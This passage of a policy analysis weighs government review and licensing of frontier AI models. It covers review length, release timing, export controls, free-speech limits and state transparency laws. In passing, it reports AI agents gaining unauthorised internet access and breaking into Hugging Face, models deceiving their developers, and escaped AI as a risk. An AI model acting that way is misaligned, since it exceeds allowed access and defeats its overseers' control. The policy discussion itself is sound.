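Because of these benefits, *c* should now be the cost of a day's delay minus what defenders gain from it. Suppose each day of delay loses 1 unit of value from use of the model. Patching is worth 3 units a day at first, and this halves every 30 days because defenders fix the worst flaws first. Then *c* starts at −2, and waiting helps even if the reviewers learn nothing. It reaches zero after about 48 days, when another day's patching is worth only as much as the lost use. If on day 30 someone releases a comparable model without safeguards, the gain from patching largely disappears and *c* immediately rises to about 1.

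But *c* can be negative only if somebody is patching during the delay, and defenders gain little from a review that only a few officials know about. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, and those partners would presumably do much of the defensive work. If the developer was otherwise ready to give them access, the 30 days would postpone their head start without lengthening it. Waiting would help only if officials let defenders have access from the start of the review.

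A general release also helps with patching. Anthropic reported in May that its business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were fixing their own code, so they did not have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its June expansion of Glasswing added only about 150 organisations, and the rest have to wait while 200 organisations get a head start.

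More than 80 security leaders made a similar complaint about the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Krikorian, they called the shutdown reckless because it took tools away from defenders while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

Giving more defenders access during the delay would reduce this drawback. Since October, Anthropic has offered three levels of access to security teams it has vetted. In a test of 50 tasks reported by The Hacker News, safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users of Claude Opus 5.5, 46 for teams with the lowest level of access, which is for defensive work, and none for teams authorised to stage attacks on systems. For the teams with no tasks blocked, the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Such access lets some defenders work while the public waits, though the developer or the government has to decide whom to trust.

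### What else a day's delay costs

Outside researchers also have to wait, so they find problems later. Dean Ball argues that safeguards improve through large-scale use. If he is right, a developer could have worse safeguards on launch day after a long review than it would have had after a month of sales. In his June essay, *What Should Be Done*, Ball adds that people learn what a general-purpose technology is for by using it. He expects new organisations built around AI to discover uses that existing ones would not. Nobody can quantify such discoveries in advance, so a regulator could easily leave them out of *c*.

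The commercial cost of shortening a model's few months in the lead is easier to estimate. Suppose Larch would earn $10 million a day for 120 days, until a rival's model drove down the price. If Larch's release were delayed by 30 days and the rival's were not, the developer would lose $300 million.

If the same review also delayed the rival by 30 days, Larch's 120 profitable days would start later but last just as long. The developer would lose far less, mainly the use of the money for a month. Much of the commercial harm therefore comes from delaying one company and not its competitors. The framework completed in August excludes open models, so a developer of closed models would face some competitors that did not have to wait.

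Ball's larger economic warning is about restrictions with no end date. He writes that companies are building data centres because they expect to sell AI to the whole world, and that no one would spend $100 billion to serve about 100 approved customers. If investors believed the government would keep the market that small, they might panic, which would also affect energy and heavy industry. A review with a firm 30-day limit would not create the same fear.

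Experience in Europe also suggests that uncertainty is an important cause of delay. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection rules. These rules are broadly similar in the EU and UK, but the EU took longer to clarify how they applied to language models and enforced them more aggressively.

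The delays usually had little practical effect. Europeans had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late, and developers there could build applications with it from the first day. Delays also became less common over time, possibly because the rules became clearer. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months and were not yet enforceable. None of the rules in the study was a licence for frontier models, so the figures are better evidence of how companies respond to legal uncertainty than of how much delay a licence would cause.

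### Thirty days, ninety days and the release calendar

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, told journalists that cutting the government's access from 90 days to 30 in the draft order would let laboratories take part without delaying new releases. That is possible if they hand over each model a month before it is ready to launch.

Ninety days is a long time at the current pace of development. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners on April 7 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 63 days later. By early October it was offering Mythos 5.1. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 63 days and has to wait 90 days before selling each one. By the time customers received a model, its successor would have been finished for 27 days. With a 30-day wait, each model would be on the market for 33 days before its successor was finished.

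If review delays every model by two weeks, the public stays about two weeks behind where it would be without review, and the gap doesn't grow with each release. This holds as long as reviews don't delay work on the next model and officials can keep up with applications. Officials might struggle to keep up because releases tend to come in clusters. Between November 12 and 24, 2025, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a frontier model. If four developers applied at the same time and a single team reviewed one model at a time, taking 21 days for each, the last developer would wait 84 days.

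The restrictions of 2026 were shorter than either limit. Anthropic trained a new classifier during the 19 days Fable 5 was off the market, so most of that time may have been spent on a repair that the formula treats as instant. OpenAI's 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 began after officials had already had the model for about a month. With the good cyber test, 13 days at the start of a review prevent 58 units of harm, but 13 days after a month of testing prevent only about 3, less than the 13 units lost by delaying release. The preview would be easier to justify if the roughly 20 companies taking part found problems that officials had missed, or used the time to prepare their defences.

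Making a review a week or two longer or shorter may matter little. The illustrative numbers offer some support for this: with a good test, the review's value is 45 units at 13 days, rises to 49, and falls back to 46 by 30 days. Whether the test works matters more than whether the review takes two weeks or four. A short delay is also easy to plan for if everyone knows when it will end. A week or two is more likely to matter when the review has no fixed end, when the test is so weak that even the second week is wasted, or when AI research is moving so fast that the company makes a large advance internally in two weeks.

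### Work that must be done before release

The length of a review may matter less than how the deadline affects the quality of the work. Some safety researchers warn that anything a developer must complete before a launch will be rushed. AI companies are already in a great hurry, and launches are complicated and involve many teams. If a safety report is the only thing delaying a launch, managers will press the staff responsible to finish it on time, even if its quality suffers. The company's few safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to help.

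Recent events offer some evidence of the pressure to release quickly. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, recounts that Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 surpassed ChatGPT on important benchmarks. OpenAI moved resources to speed up its next release, and managers reportedly overruled employees who asked for more time. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development or delay deployment if its safety measures fell behind.

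Rushed testing lowers *m*, because officials can find only what the tests could reveal. If rushing halves *m* from 0.8 to 0.4, the best review length drops from 21 days to 14, and the review's value falls from 49 units to 16.

Developers could do some of the same work without delaying launches by reporting every quarter, or within a month after each release. But nobody would then have assessed a particular model before its risks began. Officials would rely on evidence about earlier models, which works if progress is gradual and developers build safeguards that can cope with models several months ahead. If AI research accelerates sharply, officials may learn little about a new model from evidence gathered the quarter before.

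A deadline can also help safety staff, since managers who want to launch have to give them the time and money to finish. This depends partly on the rules for the review period. If the period always ends after 30 days, a developer loses nothing by submitting poor evidence. If it starts only when officials accept the evidence as complete, poor evidence delays the launch, so managers have a reason to support careful work. But officials can then extend the delay indefinitely by asking for more evidence.

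### Minimum standards or waiting periods

Qi studies this difference between meeting a standard and waiting for a fixed time. The paper, which Qi describes as preliminary, models two firms developing rival AI systems. The systems improve with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and better systems do less harm. The first firm to release gets more than half of the market (70 percent in the main example), so each firm wants to release just before the other. Both release after 0.38 units of time, although waiting until 2.64 would be best for society.

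A minimum quality standard solves the problem. If neither firm may release a system until it is as good as it would be at 2.64, neither gains by rushing. Social welfare, which Qi measures as the total value of the systems minus the harm, rises from −0.587 with no rule to 0.705 with the standard.

Qi also claims that a mandatory waiting period makes matters worse. Under this rule, a firm announces that its system is finished, stops improving it, and may release it only after a fixed wait. Qi concludes that firms would move their announcements earlier by the length of the wait and so release systems that are less finished. With a wait of half the 0.38 units, welfare would fall to −1.144.

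This conclusion does not follow from the paper's own equations. The firms discount future money at a rate *r*, so a wait of length Δ multiplies the payoffs from going first and going second by the same factor, e^(−*r*Δ). The factor cancels out when a firm compares the two. Both firms therefore announce at 0.38, the time they would have released without the rule, and the quality of their systems does not change. In Qi's example, welfare would be about −0.58, almost the same as with no rule.

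A freeze could still reduce quality by stopping work on safeguards during the review. Suppose Larch's developer has to launch by May 1 because a rival exempt from review will launch then. If the review takes 30 days and the model must not change during that time, the developer has to submit the version it has on April 1 and loses a month of work on the safeguards. Officials could avoid this by letting developers strengthen safeguards during the review and retesting only the changed parts.

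Qi's assumptions also limit what the result about standards can show. Qi assumes that a better system is always safer, but Mythos was worrying because it was so capable. A standard for frontier models would have to measure safeguards and behaviour separately from ability, and officials do not yet have such a standard for most dangers. Qi acknowledges that a poorly defined standard may work as a delay in practice. The waiting period in the paper involves no useful testing, so it cannot uncover a danger that would justify the delay. Qi accepts that the benefits of screening could outweigh the drawbacks.

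If officials can define what makes a model safe enough, they should let a developer release it as soon as it meets that standard, even if that takes only four days. A fixed waiting period makes more sense when the time itself is useful, as it is for defenders who are patching software.

### Early approval with the option to withdraw

Officials can accept a shorter review if they can correct a mistake afterwards. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, analyse this choice for risky products in general. In their model, a regulator is initially unsure whether a product is good or bad for society. Before the product goes on sale, the firm pays for tests, and the results gradually change everyone's estimate of the chance that it is good. Once it is on sale, people keep learning from experience at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm in the meantime.

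The best policy sets three cut-offs for the estimated chance that the product is good. The firm should give up if the estimate falls below the lowest, start selling if it rises above the highest, and withdraw the product from sale if it later drops below the middle one. Testing before the sale and learning after it are partial substitutes, so a regulator that learns quickly from use can approve a product with less evidence.

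Without intervention, the firm would sell at once and never withdraw the product, because it does not bear all the harm a bad product does. It also does not receive all the benefits of a good one. Henry and colleagues compare three ways to change the firm's behaviour: making it pay for harm (liability), ordering it to withdraw a bad product, and requiring approval before sale.

The right mixture depends on how much a good product benefits the public beyond what the firm earns. If that extra benefit is large, as in the paper's example of a vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic, the firm may spend too little on testing because it gains too little from success. The regulator should then approve more readily, be slower to order a withdrawal, and protect the firm from liability. If the extra benefit is small, the regulator should keep approval and withdrawal at the ideal standards and use liability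 to discourage excessive experimentation.

Applied to frontier models, the theory would favour fairly early approval if defenders, researchers and users gain much more than the developer earns. But its main calculation assumes that a firm can withdraw a product at no cost, and that the firm and the public see the same test results. The second assumption is far from true of AI companies. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a related case in which important information arrives only after an activity has begun, when stopping and reversing the activity is costly. They work out when a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision.

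The formula for the length of a review can include withdrawal. If withdrawing a dangerous model after release would prevent a share *w* of the harm, the review can prevent only the remaining 1 − *w*. With the good cyber test, the best review length falls from 21 days to 14 when *w* is one half, and to zero when *w* is seven eighths.

Anthropic showed in June that a developer can switch off a closed model within hours, so *w* may be fairly high for gradual harms such as increasing cyberattacks. It would be close to zero if the first sign of danger was a pandemic or an AI that had already escaped. It is also close to zero for open weights, because nobody can recall the copies. By this reasoning, open models need the longer review, but the August 2026 framework covers only closed ones.

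## What officials could do with the power to refuse

Officials could refuse a release for reasons other than preventing harm, a possibility that the calculations about the length of a review leave out. A developer with a finished model waiting for approval has a strong reason to give officials whatever else they ask for. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration could use this leverage to extract concessions, perhaps for good purposes at first and later to restrict speech. Officials could also influence who gets a model early and which company sells first.

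People who disagree about AI risk share this objection. They fear that officials will decide without published rules, punish companies they dislike, favour insiders with early access, and let the largest developers shape the system to suit themselves. The events of 2026 provide partial evidence about each fear, although no licensing statute was in force.

### Decisions without published rules

This objection has the strongest evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June action against Fable 5 "the worst version" of a licensing system. Officials acted after the model was on sale, without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger.

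Accounts from the government's side also differed on what Anthropic had to do. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, but it had little control over the government's defences.

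The August framework might have ended the improvisation, but the White House has kept it secret. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, had already rejected the claim that participation would be voluntary, calling the June order a "de facto mandatory" licensing requirement in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. If he is right, developers must satisfy rules that the public cannot read. Conner notes that it is also unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

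The lawsuit over the framework has revealed a little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government withheld the main documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. According to Bot Mutiny, the only record the government identified on the framework's legal authority was a draft executive order that included discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The draft was dated May 24, nine days before the president signed the final order.

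The government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and it also cites commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. Some of this is reasonable, because a published test could help developers train models to pass it, and lawyers' advice is normally private. But officials could state which law they rely on, and how a developer can challenge a decision, without revealing the tests or the legal advice.

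### The dispute with Anthropic

A court ruling supports the fear of retaliation, though the case wasn't about a model release. Early in 2026, Anthropic publicized a disagreement with the Pentagon over safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump banned the company's products across the government, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

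On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that these measures were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it proper notice and not followed its own procedures. The government won on some lesser points, including a separation-of-powers claim.

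Lin did not rule on the June export order, and the evidence about its motive is mixed. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. But the complaint came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, and officials lifted the controls within three weeks. They also asked OpenAI, with which they had no such feud, to limit GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, concedes that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

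The same article suggests that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI was already showing the model to officials before the June order, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation.

The article also says it is easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to what models say. The administration's order against "woke AI" shows its interest in the subject, but there is no public evidence that it made such a demand a condition of release.

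Even the suspicion of retaliation can make the public less safe. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model. If no law requires disclosure, its executives may hesitate to tell an administration that could respond arbitrarily, and officials would lose time to prepare defences. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suspect that passing the 2026 process depended at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety.

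### Who counts as a trusted partner

Executive Order 14409 gives "trusted partners" early access to covered models without defining the term. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order also sets no limit on how long this access lasts. A developer and the government could restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of being selected.

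When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 preview, it said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. Axios reported that officials approved each partner, and the index of withheld records supports that report. Bot Mutiny counts 28 records in the index, almost all of them emails to AI laboratories, that identify partners cleared for access before release. The first dates from June 25, the day before the preview began, and the last from September 17, more than two months after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, so officials seem to have continued approving partners for other models.

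The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's cyber office. This suggests that developers proposed the names and officials approved them. That process would favour companies that already buy from a leading laboratory, even if nobody intended it to. The government has withheld the names, so it is unknown whether officials rejected anyone for political reasons. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could give one political party's national committee a new model before an election and deny it to the other. It presents this as a hypothetical, and there is no sign that it has happened.

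Officials have also restricted access to models for reasons other than danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that when the White House stalled a wider rollout of Mythos, one important reason it gave was a shortage of computing power. If officials could refuse a licence on such grounds, they could use licensing to ration access when computing power is short, as well as to keep dangerous models off the market.

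Foreign governments have even less protection. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, a presidential memorandum issued the week before the June order had directed agencies to ensure that no company could cut off an AI system the American military depends on. The order then made Anthropic cut off allied governments, many of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight".

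### Whether the largest developers would capture the system

The Chokepoint State article argues that the June order invites regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The order tells agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. Leading companies could help write the rules, become trusted partners and use the government's approval to shut out competitors. On the day the order was signed, OpenAI published a nine-page proposal for governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. From a free-market perspective, AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that a licence could protect established companies from competition.

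Developers' role in designing the framework is documented, but any benefit to them is mostly conjecture. The 2026 restrictions applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that supposedly stood to gain. The framework exempts open models, including those of smaller competitors, and OpenAI objected to making the preview procedure permanent. A permanent licensing system might suit large companies better, since they can more easily pay for tests and lawyers and would know the officials from previous applications.

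### Whether export controls reach a hosted model

Commerce relied on export law in June because it had no statute for licensing AI. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the department's letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on June 16. In the letter, Commerce told the company that it needed a licence to export the two models, a requirement the department can impose on a named company without notice. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But it restricted all foreign nationals, and it did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

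It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. People who used Fable 5 saw its answers but not its weights or source code.

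Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might copy the model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government's authority is at least plausible. Export law clearly covers model weights, but customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect a developer's foreign employees. The law might also cover particular answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon. He doubts that it covers remote use in general, and notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend it that far. A company called Legion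 Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

Export control would be a poor basis for a lasting licence even if the courts accepted it, because it is aimed at foreigners. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, but a developer with that ability might have continued selling to Americans.

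*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that a lasting licensing requirement would need an act of Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it takes control of something of great economic and political importance. The doctrine would almost certainly apply to a requirement that an agency approve every frontier model.

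### When a licence restrains speech

An act of Congress would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from expressing something before they do it instead of punishing them afterwards. A release licence may be a prior restraint if part of a model counts as speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or the output of a language model does. Mark and Scher make these predictions:

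| Part of the model | Does the First Amendment probably protect it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training and inference algorithms | Yes | People write them in readable code and discuss them with one another |
| Weights | No | They are numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody uses them to express ideas to another person |
| Answers | Yes, as the speech of the person using the model | People use the model to express themselves, but the model has no speech rights of its own |

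Other legal writers disagree about how far the First Amendment protects AI models and their answers. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) takes the position stated in its title. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a safety law would restrict weights because of what they can do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. But another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech, because they are models of expressive activity. Salib doubts that AI answers are protected speech, but thinks they receive some of the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking and listening.

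If Mark and Scher are right, a licence for closed models may raise a more serious speech question than one for open weights, because it limits what customers can use a model to express. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has also left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licence for weights include First Amendment safeguards, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

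Courts almost never let the government forbid a publication outright. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War because it could not show that publication was certain to cause serious and immediate damage. In 1979, a federal judge did stop a magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

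Courts treat licensing schemes more leniently if they have four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation with these safeguards would probably be constitutional. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, and the paper favours restricting dangerous models. The institute calls the analysis a starting point for future work because constitutional law is outside its team's expertise. The forecast is reasonable, but it comes from supporters of strict regulation, and a court could well disagree.

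Whether a licensing law survived in court would depend largely on what the licence tested. If a court thought the law targeted particular content, such as instructions for making a pathogen, the government would have to prove a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think it could do so for biological weapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that they were planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher are less sure that courts would accept the danger of losing control of an AI, which some judges may find too abstract. The break-ins of summer 2026 give the government better evidence than it had when they wrote, but still no evidence of a catastrophe. A licence would therefore be hardest to defend in court if it tested for misalignment, which is also the hardest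 danger to test for.

### The case for a statute

Many critics of the 2026 interventions would keep government control but want a better procedure. Transformer's article supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases under a law written for that purpose. Rozenshtein wants Congress to provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". Krikorian, who opposed the Fable 5 shutdown, has supported attempts to make AI oversight open to review and calls export control the "least answerable" tool available. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision.

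The events of 2026 don't prove that licensing must fail, because much of the trouble came from officials working without a statute. Each safeguard would still leave a gap.

| Safeguard in the statute | What it would prevent | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for refusal | Officials inventing a reason afterwards | Officials stretch vague words such as "unacceptable risk" |
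| A deadline, with release allowed if officials miss it | Refusal by silence | Officials press the developer to withdraw and reapply |
| Written reasons and quick court review | Punishment without a safety reason | Officials rely on classified evidence that is hard to challenge |
| Published rules for choosing early-access partners | Secret political favourites | Existing customers of large developers keep an advantage |
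| The same safeguards under every law that officials use | A switch to export controls when the licence law is inconvenient | Officials make informal requests |

A licensing act would not repeal export-control law, so officials who disliked its deadlines could send another letter like the one from June 12. The Center for American Progress therefore wants the protections to apply "regardless of the authority used".

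Under these safeguards, silence would count as approval and the government would bear the burden of proof, so the licence would be close to a waiting period with a power to block release. Supporters who want stricter licensing modelled on drug approval would have to persuade courts that releasing an AI model is not speech, or that the usual safeguards do not apply.

Mark and Scher expect the slow procedures required for agency rulemaking to be the largest obstacle to approval regulation. Congress could let an agency change its standards quickly, but that would give officials more discretion and make it harder for developers to rely on the published standards.

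### What would remain of the objection

Court review protects a developer only if it can afford to wait for a judgment. Suppose officials refuse a licence for Larch, the hypothetical model, which would earn $10 million a day for 120 days before a rival caught up. If the developer has a chance *p* of winning in court and the case takes *T* days, its expected loss in millions of dollars is

*L* = 10 × (*p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × 120)

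With an 80 percent chance of winning after 60 days, the developer's expected loss is $720 million. It would do better to accept any demand from officials that cost less than that, even an improper one. If the court ruled in 10 days, the expected loss would fall to $320 million, and if clear criteria also made victory certain, it would fall to $100 million. Clear criteria and fast courts would reduce officials' leverage but not remove it. Anthropic's case over the supply-chain designation took about half a year to reach judgment, although Lin had suspended the measures in the meantime. A developer would need an equally quick temporary order to release its model before judgment.

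Misalignment has no reliable test, so clear criteria for it are also hard to write. A law covering that danger would have to rely on officials' judgement, and an official who wanted to punish a company could refuse it a licence and claim the model was misaligned. This is one more reason to limit licensing reviews to dangers that evaluators can measure.

The safeguards against arbitrary decisions may also make regulatory capture more likely. Mark and Scher suggest modelling the government's tests on the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, because using industry standards would help show that the rules are narrow. But this would make the two companies' definitions of danger official, and competitors would have to meet standards that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for themselves. Congress could reduce the problem by having outside researchers and smaller developers help write the standards,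 though this would take longer.

Informal pressure is the hardest to control by law. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so there was no order for a court to review. A statute could require officials to put every such request in writing and publish it within weeks. Companies might still prefer to settle privately, especially if they expected to need approval again soon. A developer that finished a model every 63 days would need approval about six times a year. A power to block releases would also give officials leverage, but each time they used it they would have to bring and defend a case against a particular model.

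## Transparency requirements built on evaluations

Under a transparency requirement, a developer must test its models and disclose what it finds, but it decides whether to release them. Officials therefore have less leverage than they would if the developer needed their permission. The three American state laws on frontier models are transparency requirements. This approach appeals to many people who worry about internal deployment, because a report can cover a model that the company never sells.

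### How disclosure became the compromise

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed the attorney general to sue violators, but it would not have created a licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security.

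Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting, outside checks and whistleblower protection. Wiener built much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. SB 53 dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases but kept disclosure requirements.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. By the day a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. About every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. The law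 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

The public report is due by the time a model is released, while the quarterly summary is due whether or not there is a release. The AI Futures Project's post on delayed deployment criticises tying the report to the release, because a developer that has not finished the report must either delay the release or rush the report.

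The developer of Larch, the hypothetical model, would be exempt from most of these duties because its revenue last year was $300 million, below California's cut-off for large developers. On May 1 the company would have to publish basic facts such as Larch's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It would not have to publish the cyber evaluations in which Larch outperformed every model on the market, or send the state a summary of internal risks.

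New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in spring 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The table compares the rules on serious incidents in two of the state laws and in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, as introduced in July 2026.

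| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report | Largest ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another authority in an emergency | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
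| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new under secretary of commerce and any state attorney general who asks, or the police in an emergency | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

The state fines are small for a successful company. Larch would earn $10 million a day, so a $1 million fine would equal less than two and a half hours of its sales. Under the federal bill, a developer that withheld a report for 30 days could owe $30 million, a tenth of what Larch would earn in that time.

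### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in the weeks around the June executive order. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identified the rules on frontier models as the most important part of that draft for many developers. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the new bill, which deals only with frontier models, in July. Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, said in the announcement from Obernolte's office that it covered "only" the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

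The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of SB 53, including the public report at release and the quarterly summary of internal risks. But SB 53 lets a company write its framework largely as it sees fit, while the federal bill would have the new under secretary set minimum requirements within 180 days. A large developer would also have to register before it developed or operated a frontier model. To register, it would file a statement about its ownership and contacts and pay a fee. Officials could not reject the statement on the grounds that a model was dangerous.

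The bill would let a developer postpone the public report if it released a model confidentially to selected customers for security reasons, as long as the under secretary received the report by the day those customers got access. A limited release like that of Mythos might qualify, in which case the government would learn what the model could do before the public did.

This federal bill would require more of Larch's developer than SB 53 would, because it defines a large developer using a much lower revenue threshold and adds a threshold for AI spending. If the developer's quarterly summary were due on March 31, officials would learn about the risks of using Larch internally a month before the launch. On May 1, officials and the public would see the cyber results, except what the company redacted.

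SB 53 and the federal bill also define an incident differently. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a greatly increased catastrophic risk. The federal bill counts any loss of control but does not define the phrase. It also requires the incident report to state whether the incident involved internal use.

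The difference between the two reporting rules would have mattered in the summer of 2026. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so California's deadline would have applied only if the agents' behaviour fell under the clause on deception. Under the federal bill, the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May met that standard, a report would have been due by early June, more than a month before the break-in. But OpenAI's managers still had not recognised the problem in early July, so they could not have reported it promptly.

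Congress has not passed the bill, which the House referred to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By September 17 none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

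Trahan had revised the bill by early December. The July version would have barred states from adding their own duties on the same subjects, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two other proposals compete with it. One began as an outline announced on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and the other is a Senate bill that would require approval before release.

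### Reports on a fixed schedule

To avoid the rush before a launch, some safety researchers want developers to report every quarter or, as a second choice, within a set time after each release.

A fixed schedule would also make it easier to cover models that a company uses only internally. A developer might have to report on any internal model clearly more capable than its best public one, once staff had used it for a certain time. To limit the burden, legislators could apply this rule only above a set level of capability and let developers wait a few months before publishing to avoid revealing their plans to competitors.

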